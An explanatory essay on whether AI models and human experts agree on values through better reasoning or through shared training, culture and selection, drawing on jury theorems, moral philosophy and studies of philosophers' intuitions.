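# Do More Capable Reasoners Converge on Shared Values, or Do They Merely Share a Milieu?

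## What does it mean for reasoners to share values?

Values converge when reasoners who started with different values come to hold more similar ones. Some people expect any minds that reason well enough to come to value the same things as they learn more and think harder, much as astronomers in different countries came to accept the same picture of the planets. Others attribute the agreement among experts, philosophers and AI models to a shared milieu, meaning a common background of culture, institutions, texts, training and feedback. Such a background can make the members of a group agree without any of them reasoning to the same answer.

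*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) put everyday dilemmas to ten AI models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. The models ranked ten basic values almost identically, with a correlation of at least 0.99 for every pair of models (1 is a perfect match). They may have reached these rankings separately through reasoning, or they may have picked them up from training on overlapping bodies of human writing. The correlation would be just as high either way. Before asking which explanation is right, we need to say exactly what the ten models have in common.

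### Four things that can converge

Two reasoners who "share values" may share beliefs about what is right. They may share stated values, which are what a person or model says it prefers or approves of when asked. They may share enacted values, which show in what they choose or do. Or they may share final goals, which are the things they want for their own sake.

People can agree on one of these and disagree on another. Suppose three pharmacists, Ruth, Colin and Dina, all believe that it is wrong to raise the price of a medicine during a shortage. A journalist asks what matters most to them in running a shop. Ruth and Dina say their customers' health, and Colin says profit, so the three share a belief but not their stated values. When a shortage comes, Dina doubles her prices and Ruth does not, so those two share stated values but not enacted ones. Colin also holds his prices, because he thinks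 customers remember who overcharged them. Ruth and Colin now behave alike in pursuit of different final goals, and an observer could not tell this from their prices. The difference would show only when their goals favored different prices, such as during a shortage in Colin's last month before he sells the shop and moves abroad.

Economists have long used a version of this distinction. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) apply it to language models in *Alignment Revisited*. They write that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals or socially desirable answers, while revealed preferences show in choices under real constraints. Researchers disagree about how real the constraints must be. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue that asking a model what it would do about a runaway trolley still yields only words, so they had 20 models start work on whichever task they picked.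 By that standard, the ten models' answers to multiple-choice dilemmas are closer to stated values than to enacted ones.

Final goals are the hardest of the four to observe, since an outsider has to infer them from behaviour across many situations. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Because the thesis is about final goals, agreement in beliefs or words does not by itself count against it.

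### Agreement, convergence and trade-offs

Reasoners agree when their values are similar at one moment, and they converge when their values become more similar over time. To show convergence, a researcher needs reasoners with different starting points and at least two measurements. If the value rankings of two countries correlate at 0.95 in one decade and at 0.90 in the next, the countries agree strongly but are becoming less similar. A single test of ten models can establish only agreement. Comparing weak models with strong ones does not show how the same reasoner changes over time, because developers train the strong models separately, often on different data and with different methods.

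What people agree on also depends on how specific the question is. Almost everyone will say that fairness matters, which is easy to say until fairness conflicts with something else. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, start from the premise that priorities are relative and show only when values compete. They gave ten models an abstract questionnaire and then a set of concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, eight of the ten models gave lower priority to concern for all people and for nature than they had in the questionnaire, and all ten gave higher priority to care for people close at hand. The models mostly shifted in the same direction, so they still agreed with one another, but the questionnaire alone would have given a wrong picture of the priorities they shared.

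Models do disagree when the conflict between values is harder. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that each set two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user who meets the board in half an hour asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult and often gave the user a strong opinion, so these figures don't estimate how often models differ in ordinary use.

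Models correlate at 0.99 in one study and disagree on tens of thousands of cases in another. The studies used different models and questions, but averaging probably explains some of the difference. Suppose models A and B each face the same 100 choices between honesty and loyalty, and each picks honesty 60 times. Their value profiles are identical. Yet if A picks honesty on questions 1 to 60 and B on questions 41 to 100, they give the same answer to only 20 questions. The ten-model correlations compare profiles of this kind, which record how often a model chose each value but not on which questions.

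Counting verdict by verdict avoids that problem but creates another. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios and found that all five reached the same verdict on 79. On the other 21, agreement was no better than chance, partly because Madur selected those scenarios for having at least one dissenter. Five models form ten pairs, and a single dissenter leaves only six of them in agreement. The disputed scenarios averaged 5.4 agreeing pairs, which implies a lone dissenter in roughly seven cases out of ten. Moral philosophers also disagree about many of these scenarios.

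### What "more capable" means

A person can be a more capable reasoner by knowing more, by having greater cognitive ability (which intelligence tests try to measure), or by having trained in a discipline. Each of these advantages bears differently on the question of shared values. Knowledge can bring people into agreement simply by settling the facts they were arguing about. The effects of better reasoning and a shared milieu are hardest to separate in the case of training, because people who spend years practising argument also spend those years among the same teachers and books.

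The usual measures of an AI model's capability are its size, benchmark scores and use of extended reasoning. Size is the number of weights, or adjustable connection strengths, in the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that recent gains have come increasingly from later training and extra computation during use, so size alone has become a poor guide. Benchmarks are standard tests, and they become less useful as more models score near the maximum. Wang and colleagues rejected MMLU, a common exam of general knowledge, because many of their models already scored near its ceiling. They used a composite index instead, on which the 20 models ranged from 12 to 57.

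Extended reasoning means having a model produce intermediate steps before it answers. It is the most useful of these measures here because researchers can switch it on and off in the same model, which holds the model's training fixed. Madur did this, but the amount of reasoning varied widely between models. One model averaged 33 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning per answer and another averaged 2,639, so "with reasoning" did not mean the same thing for each.

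### How a model comes by its values

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model with wide knowledge but no settled way of behaving. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves. They may show it examples of good answers, reward answers that human raters prefer, or reward answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics. Because post-training tends to raise a model's scores and shape its values at the same time, a link between high scores and particular values is little evidence that reasoning produced those values. Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare with the finished ones, so they could not tell which stage produced the preferences they found.

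In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the character that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes using the document at several stages of training, with Claude itself generating further training material from it. Askell and Carlsmith hope that the model will not only obey these values but, after careful reflection, endorse them as its own. If it did, an observer could not tell from the endorsement alone how much the reflection had contributed, because the model had already been trained to hold those values.

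### Moral realism and its rivals

Philosophers have long asked whether there is anything for moral reasoners to converge on. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) describes a weaker view that all realists share, that moral claims purport to report facts and some of them are true. Only some realists add the independence.) The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides anti-realism into three views. Noncognitivists think that moral judgements do not aim at truth. For the philosopher A. J. Ayer, to call stealing money wrong was in effect to say "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Error theorists think that moral judgements aim at truth but are never true, which is how an atheist regards claims about God. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts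 but think that these depend on us, as a diamond's price does and its being made of carbon does not. Relativism is a separate matter, since someone could hold that duties vary from group to group and that this variation is itself an objective fact.

These views differ on how agreement relates to moral truth. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, explains the realist view that people cannot make an action right by agreeing that it is, any more than they can make a bomb safe by agreeing that it is. For a realist, agreement is at best evidence of moral truth, and everyone could agree and be wrong. For a non-objectivist who thinks that moral facts work like prices, widespread agreement might be part of what makes a moral claim true.

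### Five explanations of agreement

When reasoners agree about values, there are five main candidates for the reason, and they lead to different expectations.

- Reasoning toward truth. Each reasoner has come closer to something that does not depend on any of them, as separate survey teams arrive at the same height for a mountain. Reasoners who started far apart should then close in as they improve, and what they first learned should matter less and less.
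- Reasoning from shared premises. Two strong chess players find the same move because both want to win, and nothing follows about whether winning is worth wanting. Some moral realists think that much moral disagreement has this structure: people share fundamental principles and differ over the facts. Better information would then produce agreement, but only among those who held the principles to begin with.
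- Selection. A seminary is full of believers whether or not it has ever converted anyone. A selection effect arises when people or models with certain values are likelier to enter a group, stay in it or reach the public. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until a model meets their specifications, so a version with the wrong values may never leave the building.
- Shared sources. People agree because they had the same books and teachers. Among AI models this is the training-data effect: the models learned from overlapping texts, from similar human feedback or from each other's outputs. Learning from another model's outputs is a standard technique called distillation, in which a "student" model imitates a stronger "teacher". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their ten models may already have met, during training, the Reddit posts behind the dilemmas. Critics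 of moral realism have long made a similar point about people, arguing that given our upbringing and culture we would believe what we do whether or not there were any moral facts. An account of this type, which explains a belief without needing it to be true, is a debunking explanation.
- Artefacts of measurement. Here the test produces the agreement. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". The models took that way out between 48% and 100% of the time. A test that forces a choice turns such indecision into a ranking, and if models break their ties alike the ranking will pass for shared conviction. Even the order of the options matters. Two models that both lean toward whichever option comes first will agree for reasons that have nothing to do with values, unless researchers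 shuffle the options and correct for the lean, as Wang and colleagues did.

Examining models' internal representations does not yet show whether models that agree also reason in the same way. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama (2026) compared the representations of 16 models from eight families as they worked through 800 reasoning problems. Models built by different groups represent their inputs in similar ways, but Usama attributes this similarity to shared constraints on how they process input rather than to shared reasoning strategies. Two models with similar representations may therefore have reasoned differently to reach an answer, and so may two models that give the same moral verdict.

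The five explanations also don't exclude one another. A group of students might take their premises from the same few books, reason from them skillfully, and reach a conclusion that none of the books contains. Reasoning and a shared milieu would both have produced that agreement. The two camps disagree about whether someone who reasoned equally well but had never read the books would have reached the same conclusion.

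## When is agreement evidence of good reasoning?

Agreement is evidence for an answer when people would have been less likely to agree on it if it were wrong. A hundred passengers who read the same misprinted timetable will all expect the train to leave at 9:15, no matter when it actually leaves. But if they all say 9:15 after checking their own watches as the train pulls out, it very likely left at about that time. Agreement about values could resemble either case. An eighteenth-century theorem about juries provides a simple way to quantify the difference.

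### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. A group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and one of the answers is correct. The theorem has two conditions:

- Independence: learning that one member is right does not change the probability that any other member is right.
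- Competence: every member has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.

When both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (kept odd to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. This happens because the votes behave like tosses of a coin biased toward the right answer, and with enough tosses the favored side is almost sure to come up more often.

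Suppose ten independent reasoners choose between two answers that are equally likely beforehand. Each reasoner is right 70% of the time, and all ten choose the same answer. The odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. If all ten had copied a single source that is right 70% of the time, the odds would be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. Someone who sees only the ten matching answers can't tell which odds apply.

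Under the same assumptions, opposing votes cancel, so only the margin matters. A 55 to 45 split among a hundred reasoners would therefore also favor the majority by 4,800 to 1. Few people would trust so narrow a vote that much, most likely because few believe the hundred reasoners are independent. Competence matters just as much as independence. If ten independent reasoners are each right only 30% of the time, the odds are 4,800 to 1 against an answer they all give.

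The theorem also needs a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. This is a weaker requirement than moral realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral facts that a society constructed before the vote would meet this requirement. But if the group's own agreement makes a moral claim true, the vote cannot be evidence of a fact that already existed.

### How many opinions is a group worth?

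Voters who never influence one another may still not be independent in Condorcet's sense, because the same things may have shaped their judgements. The encyclopedia's examples include shared evidence, concepts, methods and hypotheses, and even heat or noise in the room. If a witness lies convincingly, jurors who never speak to each other will make the same mistake. A shared milieu undermines independence in the same way, by shaping the judgements of the people in it.

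Adding people to a group does not correct for misleading evidence that they all share. In Dietrich and List (2004), *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, the jurors' votes depend on the defendant's guilt only through the evidence they all saw. A bigger jury interprets that evidence more reliably but gains no new evidence. If a group's shared evidence points to the right answer on 80% of questions and to the wrong answer on the other 20%, even an enormous group will have a correct majority on only about 80% of those questions.

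A standard formula expresses the loss as an effective number of independent reasoners, meaning how many independent opinions a group of partly dependent ones is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked with an early version of the idea. Take n estimates with the same variance v, and let r be the average correlation between pairs of them. The average of n independent estimates would have variance v/n. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1)r. The group's average is therefore as precise as the average of

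n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. For ten reasoners with an average correlation of 0.6, this comes to 10/6.4, or about 1.6. As the group grows, the effective number can never pass 1/r, which here is 1.67, so a thousand such reasoners are worth hardly more than ten. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) includes an extreme case, in which asking one AI model for twenty ratings of an item instead of ten would raise the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123.

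To judge whether a group can be trusted, we need r to be the correlation between its members' errors. Two students who each score 95% on a test will agree on most answers because most of their answers are right. Finding out whether they also miss the same questions takes an answer key. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used an answer key and found that nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes. Moral questions have no answer key that all sides accept, so researchers can measure how often people or models give the same moral verdict, but they cannot directly measure how often they are wrong together.

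The formula also describes the variance of an average, not the odds that a unanimous group is right. Take ten reasoners who are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6 between their errors. Their effective number is 1.6, however the correlation arises. If all ten copy one source on the same 60% of questions and think alone on the rest, the odds that a unanimous answer is right are about 2.4 to 1. If each instead decides separately whether to copy the source, and does so 77% of the time, the odds are about 6.5 to 1, because if the source were wrong, at least one member thinking alone would probably have disagreed.

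### Agreement through selection

Most people in a field can share a view that none of them learned there. Suppose that 30% of people think eating meat is wrong, and that they are four times as likely as everyone else to become animal ethicists. In a population of 100,000, 30,000 people hold the view. If 4 in every 1,000 of them enter the field, and 1 in every 1,000 of the others, the field will have 120 people who think eating meat is wrong and 70 who don't. About 63% of the field will hold the view, compared with 30% of the population, although nobody changed their mind.

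Later filters add to the effect. If all the opponents of meat stay in the field while half of the other members leave for different work, the opponents' share rises to 77%. If the field had once recruited evenly, a historian comparing surveys from each decade would see opposition to meat rise from 30% to 77%, and might well conclude that the ethicists had persuaded one another. Nobody in the example copied anyone either, so a search for copying would find nothing.

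But selection does not always make agreement worthless. Medical schools would probably turn away an applicant who denied that germs cause disease, so doctors' agreement about germs is partly a selection effect, but the schools have good evidence for rejecting such applicants. The animal ethicists in the example entered the field because they already cared about the conclusion. Their 63% is therefore no stronger evidence than the 30% of the public from which it came, unless the people drawn to the field were also better at thinking about the question.

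### Smith's case against agreement among philosophers

Julia Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, argues that on many philosophical questions, agreement among philosophers would give us no reason to believe the answer, even though philosophers often treat their failure to agree as an embarrassment. Smith grants that philosophers meet Condorcet's independence condition, which looks harder to meet than his other one. They read each other constantly, but they rarely adopt a view just because someone else holds it, and journals reward originality. Smith also cites David Estlund, who showed that people can follow opinion leaders to some degree without destroying Condorcet's result, because the effect is the same as shrinking the group.

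Smith questions whether philosophers are competent. Citing research on myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favor of what one already believes, Smith expects philosophers with strong opinions to finish an inquiry more confident in the views they started with. Their chance of being right then depends on whether they started out right, and we can't tell how many did without already knowing the answer. Smith concludes that on many questions we lack good reason to think philosophers do better than chance, and that their agreement on those questions is uninformative.

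One weakness is that Smith treats competence above one half as necessary for agreement to be informative. Condorcet proved only that such competence is sufficient when reasoners are also independent. Many philosophical questions have more than two serious answers, and in such cases agreement can be strong evidence even when most people are wrong. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and independent reasoners pick the right one 30% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other nine. If five of them give the same answer, the odds that it is correct are about 95 to 1, because their mistakes would rarely coincide.

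Philosophers' agreement can also be evidence when we don't know whether they are competent on the particular question. Suppose they are right 60% of the time on two thirds of questions and 40% of the time on the rest, and nobody can tell which questions are which. A large independent majority would be right on about two thirds of questions, so its agreement would be weak evidence, favoring the answer by 2 to 1. Smith could reply that we have no reason to expect even this slight lean toward the truth. That reply is plausible for questions about how to live, on which most people have convictions long before they study philosophy, but less plausible for technical questions in logic. Smith accepts that abstract questions provoke fewer convictions, but warns that students can become attached to an answer early in their training.

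Smith's example of such attachment also raises doubts about independence. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that most of his fellow students at Oxford believed in the distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while most of his contemporaries at Harvard did not. This could have happened without anyone deferring to anyone else, if each student weighed the arguments honestly after several years of hearing one side put better than the other. If a whole department leans the same way for that reason, counting its members separately exaggerates the evidence. Smith's conclusion may be easier to defend by denying the independence that Smith grants.

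The argument is also much stronger against agreement than against convergence. Suppose that a hundred students start out evenly divided on a question and end up 80 to 20. Myside bias should have kept them near 50 to 50, so something else must have moved them. Smith discusses philosophers who gave up views they were famous for, such as Frank Jackson, who abandoned his well-known argument against physicalism (the view that everything is physical). Smith answers that bias is only a tendency and that such conversions are fairly rare. But the stronger the bias, the more it takes to overcome it, and the more interesting it is when most converts move in the same direction. A good argument or pressure from colleagues might have moved them, and bias does not explain either.

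Lasting agreement can look like a bad sign. In *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, Helton (2022) imagines a large community of philosophers who agree on nearly all the fundamental questions for as long as the community lasts. Many readers sense that something has gone wrong. Helton argues that either such communities are defective or our present methods are too primitive to produce philosophical knowledge. Helton acknowledges that not everyone shares the intuition. The story also leaves out how the philosophers came to agree. The community would seem much healthier if dissenters had kept appearing and been persuaded than if no dissenter had ever been hired.

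### Williams's test

Smith thinks that scientists are as biased as philosophers, but that experiments can eventually overwhelm their biases. Most eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. Its defenders kept revising the theory to fit new results until this became too difficult. The agreement that followed was partly due to how burning works.

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), turned this kind of explanation into a test. When inquirers converge, we should ask whether the best explanation of their convergence involves their answer being right about how things are. Williams thought that science might pass this test but that ethics cannot, at least at a high level of generality. He did not deny that people might one day agree about ethics, but he claimed that even then it would be a mistake to think their convergence had been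 "guided by how things actually are". As Moore (2003) summarizes the view in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, the explanation would have to be historical, sociological or anthropological.

Williams accepted that people who share concepts such as cruelty, cowardice or gratitude can apply them correctly or incorrectly, and can agree because of what they see. Their agreement is harder to justify when the question is whether to use those concepts at all. Science can explain why humans see grass as green, and the explanation gives us no reason to stop trusting our eyes, since it shows how color vision helps us find our way around the physical world. A similar explanation of why a society prizes chastity would show how the concept helps people navigate that society, but it wouldn't answer a critic who asks whether theirs is a good way to live compared with others.

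In computer-checked mathematics, by contrast, a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every line follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier lines. The program rejects any proof with a gap, whoever wrote it. Mathematicians share a milieu of textbooks and teachers, and there is selection too, since most of them entered the field because they liked proofs. But this does little to weaken their agreement as evidence that a checked theorem follows from its axioms, because the check would have exposed an invalid proof.

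The check does not extend to the choice of axioms, where Williams saw an important difference between mathematics and ethics. Any consistent mathematics is part of the subject, so geometers can study a space in which parallel lines never meet and another in which there are no parallel lines, without rejecting either. But consistent ethical outlooks can conflict, and a person has to live by some rather than others. A program could confirm that breaking a promise is sometimes right given one set of moral axioms and never right given another. Everyone could accept both proofs and still disagree about whether to keep a particular promise.

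The philosopher David Wiggins was more hopeful. *Vindicating Reasons* (Longworth 2021) explains that Wiggins thought we can sometimes explain a belief by showing that someone who understands the question has no real alternative to it. People believe that 7 + 5 = 12 because there is nothing else to think, and Wiggins held that some moral beliefs might be like this too. But people brought up in a single moral tradition may also feel that there is nothing else to think. Longworth notes that, on Wiggins's account, anyone who understands such an explanation must already share the belief. Outsiders therefore could not use it to settle whether the insiders had reasoned well or had merely been brought up alike. Longworth also warns against concluding too much when such an explanation is missing, since some good reasons for a belief may be available only to people who already hold it. Failing Williams's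 test would therefore not show that a moral belief is false.

Hilary Putnam criticized the test on different grounds in the lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*. Williams had explained "how things are" in terms of a description of the world that any investigators could reach, however different they were from us. Putnam objected that such a description would leave out much of what we know. For example, physics has no terms for supply and demand, yet there are laws relating them. This is a strong objection to Williams's broader view, but the test does not depend on that view. We can still ask whether economists would have stopped agreeing about supply and demand if markets had behaved differently.

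Williams left open one way that people might reach ethical agreement, though he doubted that it would get them far. Facts about human needs and motives might show that a certain kind of life is best for human beings, and people might then converge on living it, partly through reasoning. But this agreement would depend on human nature, so minds with different needs would have no reason to share it. Williams expected humans and extraterrestrials to agree on little more than rules of mutual restraint, like those in a nonaggression treaty.

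### What would tell the explanations apart?

There are four main places to look for evidence that would favor reasoning over milieu and selection, or the reverse.

| Where to look | If reasoning produced the agreement | If milieu or selection produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting points | People from separate backgrounds move closer together as they reason better | People stay near the views they started with, however well they reason |
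| Changes within individuals | The same people change their minds after meeting an argument, mostly in one direction | People change after joining a group, or the membership changes and nobody's mind does |
| Changed training sources | New teachers or texts leave the conclusion alone, provided they supply the same facts | The conclusion changes with the teachers or texts |
| Unpopular answers | People working separately reach the same unpopular answer | Agreement is strongest on answers that were already popular |

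Agreement from different starting points is useful evidence of good reasoning only if those starting points are independent. Two countries that trade, watch the same films and send students to the same universities may grow alike through that contact rather than through argument. The starting points should also differ in their basic principles, since people who already share those may converge just by reasoning from them.

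Researchers have to follow the same people over time to detect changes within individuals. Surveying a whole profession is not enough, as the animal ethicists showed. A student's change of mind is better evidence for an argument if it comes after she reads the argument alone than if it comes during her first term in a department where everybody accepts it. Ideally, researchers would compare students who read the argument outside such a department with students who joined one without encountering the argument.

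The most direct test is to change the sources, and Cohen's observation about Oxford and Harvard is a rough natural experiment of this kind. The students were presumably about equally able, yet their views varied with their teachers. The comparison is rough because students and universities choose each other. An experimenter who could assign the teachers would also have to make sure that all the students learned the same facts. A medical student who has never heard of bacteria will reason her way to the wrong treatment, but her mistake would not show that other doctors agree merely out of custom.

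An unpopular answer is stronger evidence than a popular one because people have less reason to give it by default. Suppose everyone in a department grew up with answer A. They say A 90% of the time when it is correct, and still say it 60% of the time when the correct answer is B. One person saying A then favors A by only 1.5 to 1, while one person saying B favors B by 4 to 1. If three people working separately all say B, their agreement favors B by 64 to 1, whereas three people saying A would favor A by only about 3.4 to 1. These figures assume that the three share no other reason for choosing B. In a field that rewards originality, though, a surprising answer may be fashionable, and three capable people can make the same mistake.

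## Does expertise make people agree?

In some fields, such as chess, expertise clearly does make people agree. Grandmasters usually see the most promising moves in a position at once, while mediocre players often never consider them. Players who reliably find the best move will often choose the same one, while weaker players can miss it in many different ways. The difference in skill also shows in results, and Horvath (2022) calculates in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* that an international master would lose to an average club player about once in 175 games.

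Nurses are an even better example, because their agreement did not come from a textbook. Experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through past incidents with them and listed the cues they had used. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings.

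*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had long studied firefighters and others whose intuitions worked. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence is a poor guide, since a mistaken intuition can feel just like a skilled one.

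These conditions help explain why experts in some professions outperform those in others. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and grain inspectors, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century physician often predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

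### Which conditions does ethics meet?

Moral judgements may well follow regular patterns, and philosophers get plenty of practice at making them, but they have nothing like a blood test to show whether they were right. A chess student sees thousands of positions and soon learns from a stronger player or a computer which moves were mistakes. Horvath points out that philosophical training offers nothing close to this. A philosophy student who misjudges a moral dilemma learns only that her teachers disagree with her, or that she has contradicted something else she believes.

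Contradictions are useful feedback, but a person can resolve one by giving up either belief. Feedback from teachers can build skill, but it may be the wrong skill. A student might become excellent at predicting which verdicts a seminar will accept. Because the seminar is a regular environment with prompt feedback, it would meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for intuitive expertise in predicting the profession's opinion, whether or not that opinion was right.

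People do get feedback on some practical moral skills. A hospice nurse who tells families hard truths can see how they take the news, and she may hear months later whether they were glad to know. From this she can learn to be honest without being cruel. Her experience helps less when she knows how a family reacted and still has to decide whether honesty was worth the distress. Kahneman and Klein call being skilled at some parts of a job but not others "fractionated expertise", and they think it is the rule in most professions.

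Kahneman and Klein's collaboration shows that people can come to agree about facts without changing their attitudes. By the end, they agreed on most of the questions they had set out to argue about, but Klein still enjoyed hearing about formal procedures that failed, and Kahneman still took pleasure in the comeuppance of overconfident experts.

### Trolleys in a different order

If moral philosophers have a skill like the grandmaster's, trivial changes in a case's presentation should not sway them much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this with pairs of well-known dilemmas. In Switch, a bystander diverts a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead of five. In Push, the bystander stops the boxcar by shoving someone into its path. Most people think pushing is worse, but those who read Push first often rated the two acts as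 equally bad because they condemned Switch too.

The table gives the percentage of each group that rated the two acts the same.

| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophy PhDs with competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The similarity of the groups matters more than the slightly larger shift in the last row, which covers a subgroup of 91 philosophers. The order of the cases also affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which they often use to explain the difference between the cases. The doctrine holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. Among philosophers who had read Switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first, though all of them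 had read the same cases by then. Some had apparently reached a verdict first and then chosen a principle to fit it.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) tested whether reflection would remove the order effect. The researchers recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. They told half of each group to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the dilemmas as the others, but order affected them just as much. Across all participants, the average rating of Switch on a seven-point scale of badness rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations.

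Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a program certain to save some of the victims of a disaster and a gamble that might save all or none. Among philosophers, 79% preferred the gamble when the options described how many people would die, but 32% did when equivalent options described how many would be saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems did no better than the rest.

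The effect on principles did not reappear in the second experiment, where 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. The evidence that presentation affects philosophers' verdicts on cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it affects their principles.

People whose judgments are unstable can still agree. If every philosopher had learned about Switch before Push, the order would have influenced them all in the same direction, and they might have mistaken the resulting agreement for a shared insight. This is only a conjecture, and when the two researchers took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem, they noticed no strong relationship between the order in which a paper presented the cases and its author's conclusion.

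### In defense of the experts

Regina Rini found the 2012 results puzzling because a philosopher who has taught trolley problems for years should simply remember her verdict. Perhaps the order of the cases affected only philosophers without a settled view, who would do little harm as long as they built no theories on their verdicts. In the 2015 experiment, 40 percent of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, and order affected them about as much as it affected the others. Rini replied that people may not like to admit that their professional opinions are unstable. That is a fair reply, but the defense then depends on a group of experts with stable opinions whom nobody has yet identified.

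In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen argues that skill with thought experiments involves considering cases in their theoretical context and alongside related ones, so questionnaires about isolated cases are a poor test of it. The reflection condition partly met this objection, but its median participant spent only 98 seconds on the first dilemma. A philosopher may spend years on a paper about one dilemma, with colleagues looking for mistakes. Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen go further, denying that philosophers base their conclusions on intuitions at all. They examined famous thought experiments and found that the philosophers who devised them usually argued for their verdicts. Horvath accepts this, despite concluding that philosophers' intuitive expertise is "largely a myth". If Deutsch and Cappelen are right, the experiments tested a skill that philosophers don't much need and did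 not measure how well philosophers argue.

Later experiments have been slightly more favorable to the experts. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers but toward a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to approve of making the noise when the question mentioned the five being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed. The wording had no significant effect on the philosophers. Across all five scenarios, however, framing influenced both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. When asked about the philosophers' advantage on the shark scenario, Wiegmann acknowledged that the result would not survive a correction for multiple tests, but was willing to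 bet that it would replicate.

In a chess study that Horvath describes, the order of problems affected masters but not grandmasters. If people become resistant to such influences only at the very top of a field, and only after years of precise feedback, we should not expect many philosophers to become resistant.

One study of laypeople is more encouraging for moral expertise. Most people say that a chairman who knowingly harms the environment while pursuing profit does so intentionally, but that one who knowingly helps it while pursuing profit does not. Philosophers' intuitions tend to differ from the public's. In *Philosophy's New Challenge*, Pinillos, Smith and colleagues found that laypeople were more likely to answer as philosophers do when they judged under better conditions for thinking. These people had not been trained in a philosophy department, so shared training is a poor explanation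 for the shift. But the question is about what counts as intentional, and two people could agree on that while having quite different values.

### Learning the verdict or learning the skill

Researchers need to follow students through philosophical training to find out what it does. Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel did this with 226 philosophy undergraduates in Warsaw. They asked the students about the same thought experiments after each semester and used cognitive science students as a comparison group. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?* (2023) quotes their findings at length.

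If students were acquiring a general skill, their verdicts should have changed on many cases, including ones they had never discussed. The researchers found no persuasive evidence of this. During and after the second year, when the students took a required ethics course, their answers changed on two moral cases, including Judith Jarvis Thomson's violinist, in which you wake to find that a stranger will die unless he stays connected to your kidneys. Their answers did not change on the experience machine, which offers a lifetime of perfectly convincing, pleasant illusions. The researchers suggest that many students adopted the standard verdicts because they had to know them for class.

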